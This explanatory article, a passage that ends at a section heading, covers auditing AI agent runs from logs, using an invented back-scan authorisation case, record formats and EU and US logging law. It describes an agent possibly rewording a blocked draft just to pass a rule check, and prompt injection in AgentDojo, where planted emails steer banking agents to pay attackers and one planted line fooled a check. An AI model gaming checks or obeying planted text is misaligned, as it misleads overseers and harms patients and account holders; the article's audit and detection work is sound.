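# Reviewing an AI agent's behaviour from its records, without running it again

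## What the reviewers need to know, and why they cannot simply run the agent again

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking steps, such as looking up a file, querying a database or sending a message, with little human direction. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send anything by itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, as well as the prompts and the rules for when to stop.

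In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a run (one execution of an agent on one task) into inputs, a loop and outputs. The inputs are the task, the scaffold's settings and any standing instructions from the company that provides the model. In the loop, the scaffold passes this text to the model, and the model writes a reply that usually contains a tool call (a request to use a tool). The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text to the model at the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or action, or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run can take a handful of calls or thousands. Because the inputs come from several parties, reviewers can find it hard to establish exactly what text the model received.

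Health care is one field where people have to judge the work of an agent they did not build. In the United States, insurers pay for many scans and drugs only if the hospital first justifies them. In this process, called prior authorisation, hospital staff assemble documents from the patient's chart and the insurer compares them with its written policy. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 4 December 2026) reports that the insurer Humana and the Louisiana hospital system Ochsner are testing AI inside Ochsner's medical record system to automate most of the request process.

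Agents make mistakes at this work. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated cases in a set of 20 imitation healthcare applications, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best of 30 pairings of model and scaffold completed 29.3% of the prior authorisation tasks. Those models date from the first half of 2026 and the rate has probably changed since, but the errors show what a reviewer has to look for.

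### An invented case: a request for a back scan

In this invented case, a hospital uses an agent to prepare authorisation requests, and a doctor has ordered an MRI scan of a patient's lower back.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| E1 | The agent receives the request. |
| E2 | The agent reads the patient's chart, which shows four weeks of physiotherapy. |
| E3 | The agent retrieves version 7 of the insurer's policy, which requires six weeks of physiotherapy or a warning symptom. |
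| E4 | The agent writes a first draft that wrongly gives six weeks of physiotherapy. An automatic rule check blocks the draft. |
| E5 | The agent writes a second draft, which cites weakness in the patient's leg instead. |
| E6 | A nurse approves the request. |
| E7 | The agent sends the request to the insurer. |

Real policies look much like the one in E3. The guideline from Evolent (2026), a company that writes imaging criteria for health plans, allows a lower-back MRI after at least six weeks of failed conservative treatment within the last six months, or for certain new neurological signs, including muscle weakness in a limb. Cohere Health's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI), Lumbar Spine* (2025) sets the period at four weeks. The invented patient would therefore meet Cohere Health's waiting period but not Evolent's.

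A policy's wording also changes between versions. In Evolent's marked-up copy, an editor replaced "increased" muscle tone with "decreased" in the list of qualifying signs. A reviewer with the wrong version could mark a correct request as an error, or an incorrect one as correct.

### Records, and the difference between watching and auditing

A run's trace is the ordered record of its messages, model calls, tool calls and results. A full trace of the scan case would include the chart text the agent received in E2, both drafts, and the output of the rule check. An audit trail is a trace that an organisation keeps, together with approvals and policy checks, so that others can later establish what happened and who was responsible. The term is older than AI agents. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an audit trail as a chronological record from which a person can reconstruct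 the activities leading to an operation, from beginning to result.

A review artifact is anything saved from a run that a person can inspect later, such as the trace, the blocked draft, the retrieved policy page, or a report built from them. In *AI to Learn 2.0*, Shintani (2026) proposes a sensible test for such material: a reviewer can examine it and its supporting evidence without using the AI that helped make it. Recorded state is the saved inputs, data, settings and versions the agent was using at a given moment. In the scan case, it includes the chart as it stood at E2 and the text of policy version 7.

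Many software teams already collect traces, but for observability, which is engineers' ability to watch a system work. A good dashboard could show an engineer that the agent produced two drafts, that a check rejected one, and how long each call took. Auditability means leaving enough trustworthy evidence to decide what happened, whether the agent kept the rules and who was responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that "authorised parties" must be able to reconstruct and verify the agent's actions during the run and after it.

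A richer dashboard could partly close the gap, since the same captured events feed both uses. But Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can still lack approvals, the identity of whoever started the run, and any protection against later edits. They set out five conditions that an auditable record has to meet.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) takes a similar view from the reviewer's perspective. Reviewers tend to start from a claim, here that the patient has leg weakness, and work backwards to the document that supports it, the action that produced or changed that document, and any check that confirmed it. A flat list of events leaves the reviewer to reconstruct these links, which takes more work the longer the run.

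### What compliance, operations and the clinician ask

The compliance officer wants to know whether the agent had permission to open this patient's chart. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) attributes a related question to an auditor: which model processed this person's data on 15 March? The compliance officer also wants to know whether the text that the nurse approved in E6 is the text that left the hospital in E7. A log entry marked "approved" can't show this, because the agent or the form software could have changed the text after the approval.

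*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a constructed example. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it, and the approval must cover that recipient and that file. For one email, a server separate from the agent had logged a user's approval for the recipient and the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Four seconds later, the mail gateway logged the delivery of a file with the same fingerprint. Three separately written records agree, so this email met the policy. For another email, the user had clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server held no approval for that recipient and file. If the server's log is complete, the second email broke the policy despite the click. In the scan case, a bare "approved" at E6 is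 weaker evidence, like the click in the chat window.

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent changes the draft and tries again, and a person approves it. Operations staff ask why there were two drafts. An auditor who sees only the email that went out cannot tell whether it was an ordinary success or a retry that got around the policy.

The scan case has the same ambiguity. After the block in E4, the agent may have found a real qualifying symptom that it had missed, or it may have tried whatever reason would get past the check. Either would produce the same request. To tell which happened, operations staff need the blocked draft, the check's message and the model's input when it wrote the second draft. The event list shows no second reading of the chart between E4 and E5, but this is weak evidence against the first explanation, because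 the relevant page may have been in the model's input since E2.

Operations also needs to know where the time went. Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed trials by cause and classed 15.6% as cases where the agent got stuck or declined to act. Nearly half of these reached the half-hour limit, while the rest were loops, cases closed too early, and refusals. A manager who sees only an unfinished request cannot tell a loop from a refusal, and the two need different fixes. In the scan case, the agent might not have caused the delay, because the second draft may have waited an hour for the nurse.

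The clinician asks whether the chart supports the leg weakness, and the seven events don't settle this. Under a guideline like Evolent's, the weakness must be new, be documented by a physical examination, and point to the lower spine. Another cause, such as damage to a nerve outside the spine, must also be unlikely. A patient's remark that "my legs feel weak" would not meet these criteria. The clinician therefore needs the examination note itself, with its date, and enough of the surrounding chart to notice a finding that the agent left out.

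Evidence that the agent opened the right page is not enough either. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, errors of clinical reasoning were the largest group of failures, at 35.4%, and a leading error across all failures was misjudging relevant evidence that the agent had in view. The agent may also have written a self-report, its own account of what it did or why. A self-report can direct the clinician to a page in the chart, but the clinician still needs to read that page.

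If the nurse approved the second draft without seeing the blocked first one, the approval is weaker evidence for the compliance officer and the clinician than it appears, because the nurse had no reason to suspect that the leg weakness was a second choice.

### Why not run it again?

Instead of relying on the records, reviewers could give the agent the same request again and watch what it does. This could mean either of two procedures, and authors use the word "replay" for both. Playback executes the surrounding software again with saved model and tool responses, and makes no new model calls. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) uses "replay" mainly in this sense. Its system returns the recorded response when a request matches a recorded one. A live rerun runs the agent again with new model calls, which is what Khatchadourian (2026) means by "replay" in *Replayable Financial Agents*. The system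 in *AgentRewind* (2026) combines the two by restoring the recorded responses up to a chosen step and then letting the agent continue live, which makes the new run a fork of the old one.

Playback depends on saved responses, so it cannot replace records. A live rerun has several problems in a case like the scan, although it might seem to make records unnecessary.

Many reviewers cannot run the agent again. A live rerun requires the scaffold, its settings, a connection to the hospital's systems and someone who can operate all three, which compliance officers and clinicians seldom have. Giving them the agent's credentials would also let more people open patients' charts, even though the review is meant to check who was allowed to open them.

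The model may no longer exist in the form the agent used. Many agents call a model that runs on its provider's machines, and the provider can withdraw it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that providers also change their models, and the routing that determines which model handles a request, without notice. After any of these changes, running the agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction" of the run under review.

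The data change as well. By the time someone complains about the scan request, the patient may have completed six weeks of physiotherapy and the insurer may have moved to version 8 of its policy. If the agent now wrote "six weeks", it would be right, but that would not explain how the false draft in E4 came about. Khatchadourian points out that a rerun against changed data tests something different from a rerun against frozen tool responses. A hospital that had saved the old chart and policy could restore them, but it would then be relying on its records.

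A second run that reached E7 would also send the insurer a second request about a real patient, perhaps on different grounds from the first. Chen and colleagues note that once someone has submitted a step in these workflows, nobody can edit it or run it again. Engineers can avoid sending another request by using a test copy of the system with sending switched off, but the agent may take a different path from the one it took the first time. The more basic problem is that a test run cannot show the compliance officer what the nurse approved and what the insurer received, because the approval and transmission happened only in the original run.

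## What a record must contain

The nurse's approval and the text that reached the insurer are specific to a single run, so the hospital has to decide before that run what its software will record. Nian and colleagues work out what the record must contain from the verdict an audit has to reach. They say a defensible verdict must cover what the action was, the circumstances around it, whether it followed a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each of these five parts depends on one condition, and each condition has two measures.

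| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measure | Further measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of the relevant actions that appear in the record | Share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear | Size of the missing phases, in steps or time |
| Policy checkability | Can a reviewer decide whether the agent kept the rules? | Share of rules that are decidable from the record | Delay between a breach and the moment the record reveals it |
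| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task | Average length of the chain that a reviewer can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures | Time needed to verify the record |

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when seven of these ten measures (all but the delay, the average chain length and the verification time) meet thresholds that the organisation has chosen. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, and a percentage can mislead. The scan run can be divided into six phases: request, reading, first attempt, second attempt, approval and sending. A log that omits only the first attempt, E4, still covers five of the six phases, or 83%, and the gap is a single event. It would pass an 80% threshold but leave out the block,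 which operations staff need to judge the second draft. A hospital would do better to list the phases that must never be missing, starting with blocks and approvals.

The attribution measure is stricter. For E7, the chain runs from the submission tool back through the agent to the staff member who started the run and the doctor who ordered the scan. If the log stops at the agent, the action counts as unattributed.

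### Logged actions and reconstructable actions

A log can list an action without preserving enough to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a database call whose log entry omits both the query and the data returned. Suppose a log lists all seven events of the scan run but records only each event's name and time, two of the five fields needed to reconstruct it. The log holds only 40% of the necessary fields, and nobody could learn from it that the two drafts gave different reasons for the scan.

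In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost when log entries contain too little detail. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks that tests whether instructions planted in an email or a web page can hijack an agent. They describe two banking runs that would look identical in a log of tool names, because the agent makes the same three calls in both: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the attacked run the account number appears only in a planted email.

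When Kekatos and colleagues checked only the type of action, they flagged 79.2% of the successful banking attacks but also 11 of 25 harmless runs. They flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 6 of the 25 harmless runs when they also checked the recipient and where the account number first appeared. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but across 700 harmless banking runs from all the models in the collection, using the extra fields removed 75 false alarms and added none.

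### The scan case written out as records

E4 needs two entries because the agent wrote the draft and a separate rule check blocked it. The four-character codes below stand for fingerprints, which are much longer in practice.

| | E4a: first draft | E4b: check | E5: second draft | E6: approval | E7: sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:11 | 10:02:12 | 10:02:48 | 11:04:30 | 11:04:33 |
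| Actor | Agent | Rule check | Agent | Nurse, staff number 117 | Agent, through the submission tool |
| Cause | E1, E2, E3 | E4a | E4b | E5 | E6 |
| Inputs | Request, chart pages, policy text | Draft 1, chart pages | Request, chart pages, policy text, draft 1, block message | Text on the nurse's screen | Text handed to the tool |
| Outputs | Draft 1 (3e9b) | Blocked: draft gives six weeks, chart gives four | Draft 2 (7c20) | Approved (7c20) | Sent (7c20), insurer's receipt number |
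| Versions | Model, scaffold, prompt, policy 7 | Rule set 31 | Model, scaffold, prompt, policy 7 | Approval screen 5 | Submission tool 2.8 |

The cause field records links between events, such as the one between the block message and the second draft. With only a flat list of events, reviewers have to reconstruct these links themselves. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that reconstructs them from chronological logs, but its developers concede that they have no verified examples to measure the quality of the results against. Recording the links at the time is safer. "Cause" here means only what triggered a step or supplied its inputs, so the field cannot show why the model chose leg weakness.

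The approval is a separate entry, with a person as its actor. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording every approval or waiver this way, with its reasons and scope, because organisations often leave such decisions in email threads. In the paper's invented hospital scenario, a safety team investigating an assistant that drafts visit notes needs to know which version and prompt templates were active, and how often clinicians accepted a draft with hardly any edits. For the scan case, that would mean saving the nurse's changes as well as the approval.

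The submission tool has to compute the fingerprint in E7 from the text it actually sends. If it copied the fingerprint from E6 instead, the two would always match and comparing them would be useless.

Kekatos and colleagues propose a longer list of twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and a label for how far to trust the source. Their list would capture a change to a patient's chart better than the table above does. But it has no field for the version of the model or the policy, and a reviewer of the scan case would need both.

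### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the hospital has a rule that the agent may send only text that a nurse has approved. If E6 lacked the code 7c20 and read only "Approved", the compliance officer could still see who approved, that the approval came three seconds before the sending, and that the text in E7 matches the second draft in E5. These details would suggest that the nurse approved the second draft and that the agent sent it, but E6 would no longer show which text the nurse approved.

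But the nurse may have corrected the text on the screen before approving it, and the tool may then have sent the uncorrected draft. The remaining entries would be the same in either case, so the compliance officer can no longer tell from the record whether the hospital sent the approved text, and therefore whether the rule was followed.

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition about structural rules, meaning rules that a program can check. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *S* be the steps whose entries could help to decide it. If some field in *F* is absent from the entries for every step in *S*, the rule is undecidable. The proof is that deciding the rule takes every field in *F*, and the entries for *S*, even taken together, lack one of them. This holds however many entries there are, so the hospital could log every keystroke and every millisecond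 of the run and the rule would still be undecidable.

Nian and colleagues admit that this "is not a deep result", and the main difficulty is choosing *F* correctly. If *F* lists only "fingerprint", the proposition does not apply to the damaged record, because E7 still has one. *F* must list the fingerprints of the approved text and the sent text as separate fields. A field can also be missing without its information being lost. If the hospital had saved the full text that the nurse approved, anyone could compute its fingerprint again. A reviewer can sometimes prove a breach with less than *F*. If the approval had come after the sending, for example, the agent would have broken the rule whatever the nurse approved.

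The recorded AgentDojo runs show the same effect on a larger scale. Kekatos and colleagues found no approval entries or timestamps in 1,545 banking runs, so they could not check any of these runs against a rule about a specific approval or about elapsed time.

### What to save from a run

The division of a run by Kirgis and colleagues into inputs, execution and outputs gives a checklist for the scan case:

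- From the inputs, save the request, the hospital's instructions and constraints, the scaffold's settings and any standing instructions from the model's provider.
- From the execution, save each model reply with any written reasoning, each tool call with its arguments, what the tool returned, error messages, and the work of any sub-agents or parallel branches.
- From the outputs, save the final request, together with what each checker received, the criteria it applied and the decision it reached.

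In long runs, many scaffolds replace older text with a summary when the model's input grows too long, so the full transcript no longer matches what the model saw. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. They recommend recording which constraints each summary kept and which it dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript.

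The record should include the checker's input, because checkers make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of test tasks for agents, that led evaluators to underestimate one model by 16%. In the scan case, the rule check compared the draft with the chart. If it had read an old copy of the chart, it might have blocked a correct draft, and a reviewer who saw only "blocked" would have blamed the agent. A reviewer can find the mistake if the record includes the check's input, criteria and decision.

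Retrieved documents and tool results need saving as they were at the time. A link to them is not enough, because the policy and the chart will both change. A fingerprint can confirm that a document produced later is the one the agent read, but it cannot recover a document that nobody kept. Shah and Kathrotia suggest small entries that hold fingerprints and point to full copies in a separate, access-controlled store. Their entries averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte per thousand. The full copies take more room, especially screenshots, which can take up gigabytes over a thousand entries. Screenshots also need saving during the run, because nobody can capture them again after the screen has changed.

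The record should also link each result to the call that requested it. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the text the agent read, formatted to look like a known payee, and their check accepted 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The attack stopped working when the check accepted a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had made. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still succeed.

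#### "Nothing was returned" and "nothing was recorded"

The record needs separate values for an empty result, a failed call and a result that the logging software did not capture. Suppose that in E2 the agent searched the chart for earlier imaging and the record shows no result. The chart may have held no images, the search may have failed, or it may have returned an imaging report that the software lost. The clinician would draw a different conclusion in each case.

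The same problem affects whole steps. The seven events of the scan case include no check of the second draft. The check may have passed the draft, never run, or run without leaving an entry. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure cannot distinguish a phase that did not happen from one that was not recorded, and suggest marking the start and end of each phase.

A hash chain reveals changes to existing entries, but as *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out, an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap in the chain. In the paper's experiment of 420 runs, the software relaying log entries repeatedly stopped and restarted. The number of missing actions was then estimated from the overlap between logs, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from repeated captures. With only two monitoring logs, the estimated range contained the true number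 in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the end state, meaning what had changed in the outside system, made the estimates usable. For the hospital, that record could be the insurer's own list of the requests it received.

Recording software can also report its own limits. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that stores at most 4 KB of the arguments for each tool call and marks anything longer as a shortened preview. The assistant also reports how many file links it dropped and labels failed comparisons as failed. A limit of 4 KB would cut off many authorisation requests, but the reviewer would know that text was missing.

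### Existing formats

No common format covers everything in the scan records. A good test of a format is whether it includes the nurse's approval and the text of the drafts, because the compliance officer's question can't be answered without both.

| Format | What one entry describes | Place for the nurse's approval | Text of the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | A timed operation, such as a model call | No standard field | Optional |
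| W3C PROV | A thing, an activity, or a person or program behind them | An activity linked to the nurse and the draft | Stored elsewhere, with a link |
| FHIR AuditEvent | An access to health data, or another event of interest for security | An event that names the nurse | Stored elsewhere, with a link |
| FHIR Provenance | The origin of a particular health record | A signature or a named approver | Stored elsewhere, with a link |
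| Agent Audit Trail | An agent's action | Inside the entry's free-form details | Fingerprint only |

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, and engineers are likely to have it already. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps when a provider reroutes calls. Software should also record the agent's version when it is available. However, the messages to the model are an opt-in field, so a hospital that keeps the default settings may have a timeline without any drafts. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an article by the company TinyFish, fairly criticises the fields for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the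 project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that they still had no official release on 21 August.

W3C PROV, published by the web's main standards body, is a general vocabulary for describing provenance. It suits the cause field because it has standard relations for an activity that used a document and a document that derives from another. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) objects that such a record shows how a system produced an output but does not link each claim to its evidence. A hospital could add that link by recording the claim "the patient has leg weakness" as a separate item that derives from a page of the chart, which PROV allows but doesn't require.

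The two health formats, AuditEvent and Provenance, belong to FHIR, a standard many medical record systems use to exchange data. The system that holds the chart usually writes the AuditEvent, so the entry for E2 would not depend on the agent's own log. That makes it the best record of who opened the patient's chart. Provenance, which builds on PROV, describes where a piece of health data came from and can include a signature. Neither format has a dedicated field for a model's prompt or its full input, and a blocked draft that never entered the medical record may not appear in either.

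*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most specific proposal and the least settled. It sets out twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Only an entry written before the action can show that a permission check came first. If the hospital's system crashed during E7, such an entry would also reveal the unfinished attempt. In the outcome field, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the entry was written before the action, but that the action worked if it was written afterwards. A reviewer who overlooks the timing field could therefore mistake a permission for a completed submission.

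The draft is not enough by itself for the scan case. It replaces inputs and outputs with fingerprints to protect privacy, so a clinician cannot read an examination note from the record. Each entry's "parent" link also points only to the entry immediately before it, so it would not connect the second draft in E5 with the chart page from E2.

*Agent Audit Trail* is an individual submission to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The IETF's page for the March 2026 version (Sharif, 2026) shows no assignment to any of the streams that lead to publication. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a separate individual submission. Because both are individual drafts, a hospital should not treat either as an agreed standard.

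### What existing logs leave out

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies of agent logs and found that methods for recording agents commonly keep inputs, outputs, running times and context. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. This is probably because software can observe a tool call directly, but somebody has to connect the call with the permission that allowed it. If nobody records that connection during the run, a reviewer can only infer it later.

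Kekatos and colleagues checked for missing information in three collections of recorded runs that researchers use to study attacks on agents. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC runs and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. None of the three collections had real timestamps. Without recorded approvals, general rules such as "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. On AgentDojo, five such rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs.

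These are test collections, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a hospital's logs lack approvals. But they show that an approval can be missing either because the process had no step for one or because the log didn't record it separately. An AgentDojo run contains a single message from the user, at the start, so nobody has a chance to approve anything and an approval field would have stayed empty. Kekatos and colleagues then examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents whose instructions require the user's confirmation before any change. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change, but the permission was a sentence in the conversation, not a separate entry tied to a particular action. Reviewers who find no approval should therefore check whether the process had a step for one before concluding that the log is at fault.

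Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the missing fields matter. They built 240 runs, half of them with a deliberate fault, such as the reuse of an old approval or the loss of a user's constraint. With records in the style of OpenTelemetry, they detected 23.3% of the faults and raised false alarms on 35.0% of the sound runs. With their own, fuller format, they detected 98.3% of the faults and raised no false alarms. They also identified the exact step at fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but in only 48.3% after they removed the links that trace content from one step to the next. Since they designed both the format and the faults, the 98.3% probably overstates how well the format works. The drop after removing the links is better evidence, because the two versions of the format differ only in those links and were tested on the same faults.

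### Whether five conditions are enough

A record could meet all five conditions and still be useless to the people who have to read it. If the record of the scan run were 40,000 lines of machine-formatted text, with every field present, every phase marked and every entry signed, a nurse manager with twenty minutes to read it would learn almost nothing. Nian and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their measure of surviving fields largely covers interpretability. That reply is weak because the measure counts whether fields are present, and all of them are present in those 40,000 lines.

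A better defence is that the framework of Nian and colleagues covers only rules that a program can check. A program can compare the fingerprints in E6 and E7 however messy the file is. Nian and colleagues leave open questions of meaning, such as whether an examination note supports a claim of new leg weakness. They also say that they have no formal proof that five conditions are enough.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers some support for the objection. It finds that records of agents' work often serve developers well while remaining "institutionally incomplete". Several of the systems it examined had detailed technical traces but nothing equivalent for the person whose work or account the agent had changed. Part of the problem is missing information rather than readability. In one example, a tool history shows a sent message but omits the request that authorised the recipient, a field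 the five conditions already cover.

It is useful to keep readability separate from completeness because staff can turn a complete but unreadable record into a readable report months later, but they cannot add the fingerprint that E6 never had. Some unreadable records are also incomplete. If E4b had contained only "failed rule 12", a reviewer would need the text of rule 12 as it stood that morning, and could not explain the block once the hospital had overwritten rule set 31.

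## What the law requires to be kept, and what privacy requires to be left out

The records of the scan run contain far more than the main EU and US logging rules require. Organisations must keep logs under those rules but can mostly decide what the logs contain. Privacy law limits what they may keep, because a record detailed enough for the clinician also duplicates part of the patient's chart.

### Which events the EU AI Act covers

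The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and identifying people remotely by their faces. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

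The agent in the scan case may belong to neither group, since it only prepares a request for someone else to judge. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, so a public insurer's system for judging the request is more likely to count as high-risk. Suppose, though, that a European hospital ran the scan agent and the agent counted as high-risk.

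Article 12 would then require the agent to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting a risk or a substantial modification of the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

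The blocked draft in E4 most clearly fits the requirement, because a deployer should notice when an agent adds two weeks of physiotherapy to a patient's history. But a log line with the time and the words "draft blocked" might be enough. Article 12 does not mention prompts, retrieved documents or drafts, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

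The one exception is remote biometric identification. Logs of these systems must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item resembles the nurse's staff number in E6. Article 12 has no such list for medical uses.

#### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards should eventually make the duty more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. An undated catalogue entry, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, also lists it as a final draft.

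A hospital or its supplier could follow the draft now, but would gain no legal protection by doing so. Smith explains that a system is presumed to comply with the Act when it meets European standards that build on the international work. The European logging standard went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the standard's publication date as 30 May 2027. That would leave suppliers about six months before the Act's first logging deadline.

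### Who keeps the logs, for how long, and from when

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, and Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers deployers. Providers and deployers must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other EU or national law can change that period, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

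Because the law requires companies to keep only the logs "under their control", an agent's records may be split between them. If the supplier runs the scaffold on its own machines, the hospital may control only the approval screen and the submission tool. It would then have to keep the entries for E6 and perhaps E7, while the supplier kept E1 to E5. A company that only hosts the language model might be neither provider nor deployer of the agent, and then neither article would require it to keep anything. The hospital should settle in its contract who keeps each part and how a reviewer can get it.

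Articles 12, 19 and 26 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III
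- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. But it allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's duties for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 but not those in Article 26, so the maker of a medical device might have lighter duties while a hospital using the device would still have to keep its logs. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 2 August 2028.

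If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is hard to say what counts as a significant change to an agent. A supplier might swap the language model every few months and change nothing else, and the Omnibus does not settle whether that counts. A hospital that wants to review its agent's work would be unwise to wait for the answer.

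### The US rules

Several US rules bear on the scan case, and none of them is specifically about AI agents.

The broadest requirement is the audit-control standard in the Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law (45 CFR 164.312(b)). It requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient information. The Security Rule binds health plans, most healthcare providers, the clearing houses that process claims, and the contractors that handle this information for any of them, so the standard would apply to the hospital, the insurer and usually the agent's supplier.

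The standard does not list the events or fields to record. For E2, an entry in the chart system's access log would probably satisfy it, even if nobody recorded which pages the agent passed to the model. Another part of the rule requires a unique identifier for each user. This is a good reason not to let the agent work under a nurse's login, because the access log would then show the nurse opening the chart.

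HIPAA requires organisations to keep their security documentation for six years, including written records of any activity it requires them to document. It does not set a period for keeping access logs. It is debatable whether raw logs count as such records, so a cautious hospital would keep them for six years too.

The audit-trail rule at 21 CFR 11.10(e) is stricter but applies to fewer organisations. It covers electronic records required by Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, such as a drug maker's production records or clinical trial data. Companies must keep a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of operator actions that create, modify or delete a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement,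 though companies must still meet the record-keeping rules for their products.

This rule does not cover an ordinary request for a back scan. If the scan were part of a drug trial and the agent were editing trial data, the rule could help a reviewer a good deal, because the agent could not overwrite a false first version with a corrected one. But the rule would not require an entry for E2, since reading a chart does not create, modify or delete anything.

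HTI-1, a federal health-IT rule from 2024, covers developers who seek federal certification for their medical record software. If they supply a predictive decision-support tool, they must let users see 31 facts about it, including its intended use, the data behind it and how the developer tested it. These facts describe the tool in general, so a clinician could learn what kind of patients it was tested on but not what it did on the morning of the scan request. HTI-5, which the health department proposed in December 2025, would remove this requirement if it became final, so a hospital buying software should check whether it has.

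| Rule | Who must comply | What the record must cover | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(b) | Health plans, most providers, clearing houses and their contractors | Activity in systems with electronic patient information | None stated |
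| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Organisations that keep electronic records under FDA rules | Operator actions that create, modify or delete a record | As long as the record itself |
| HTI-1 | Developers of certified health software | Facts about the tool, not about single runs | None for runs |

### No duty to reproduce the decision

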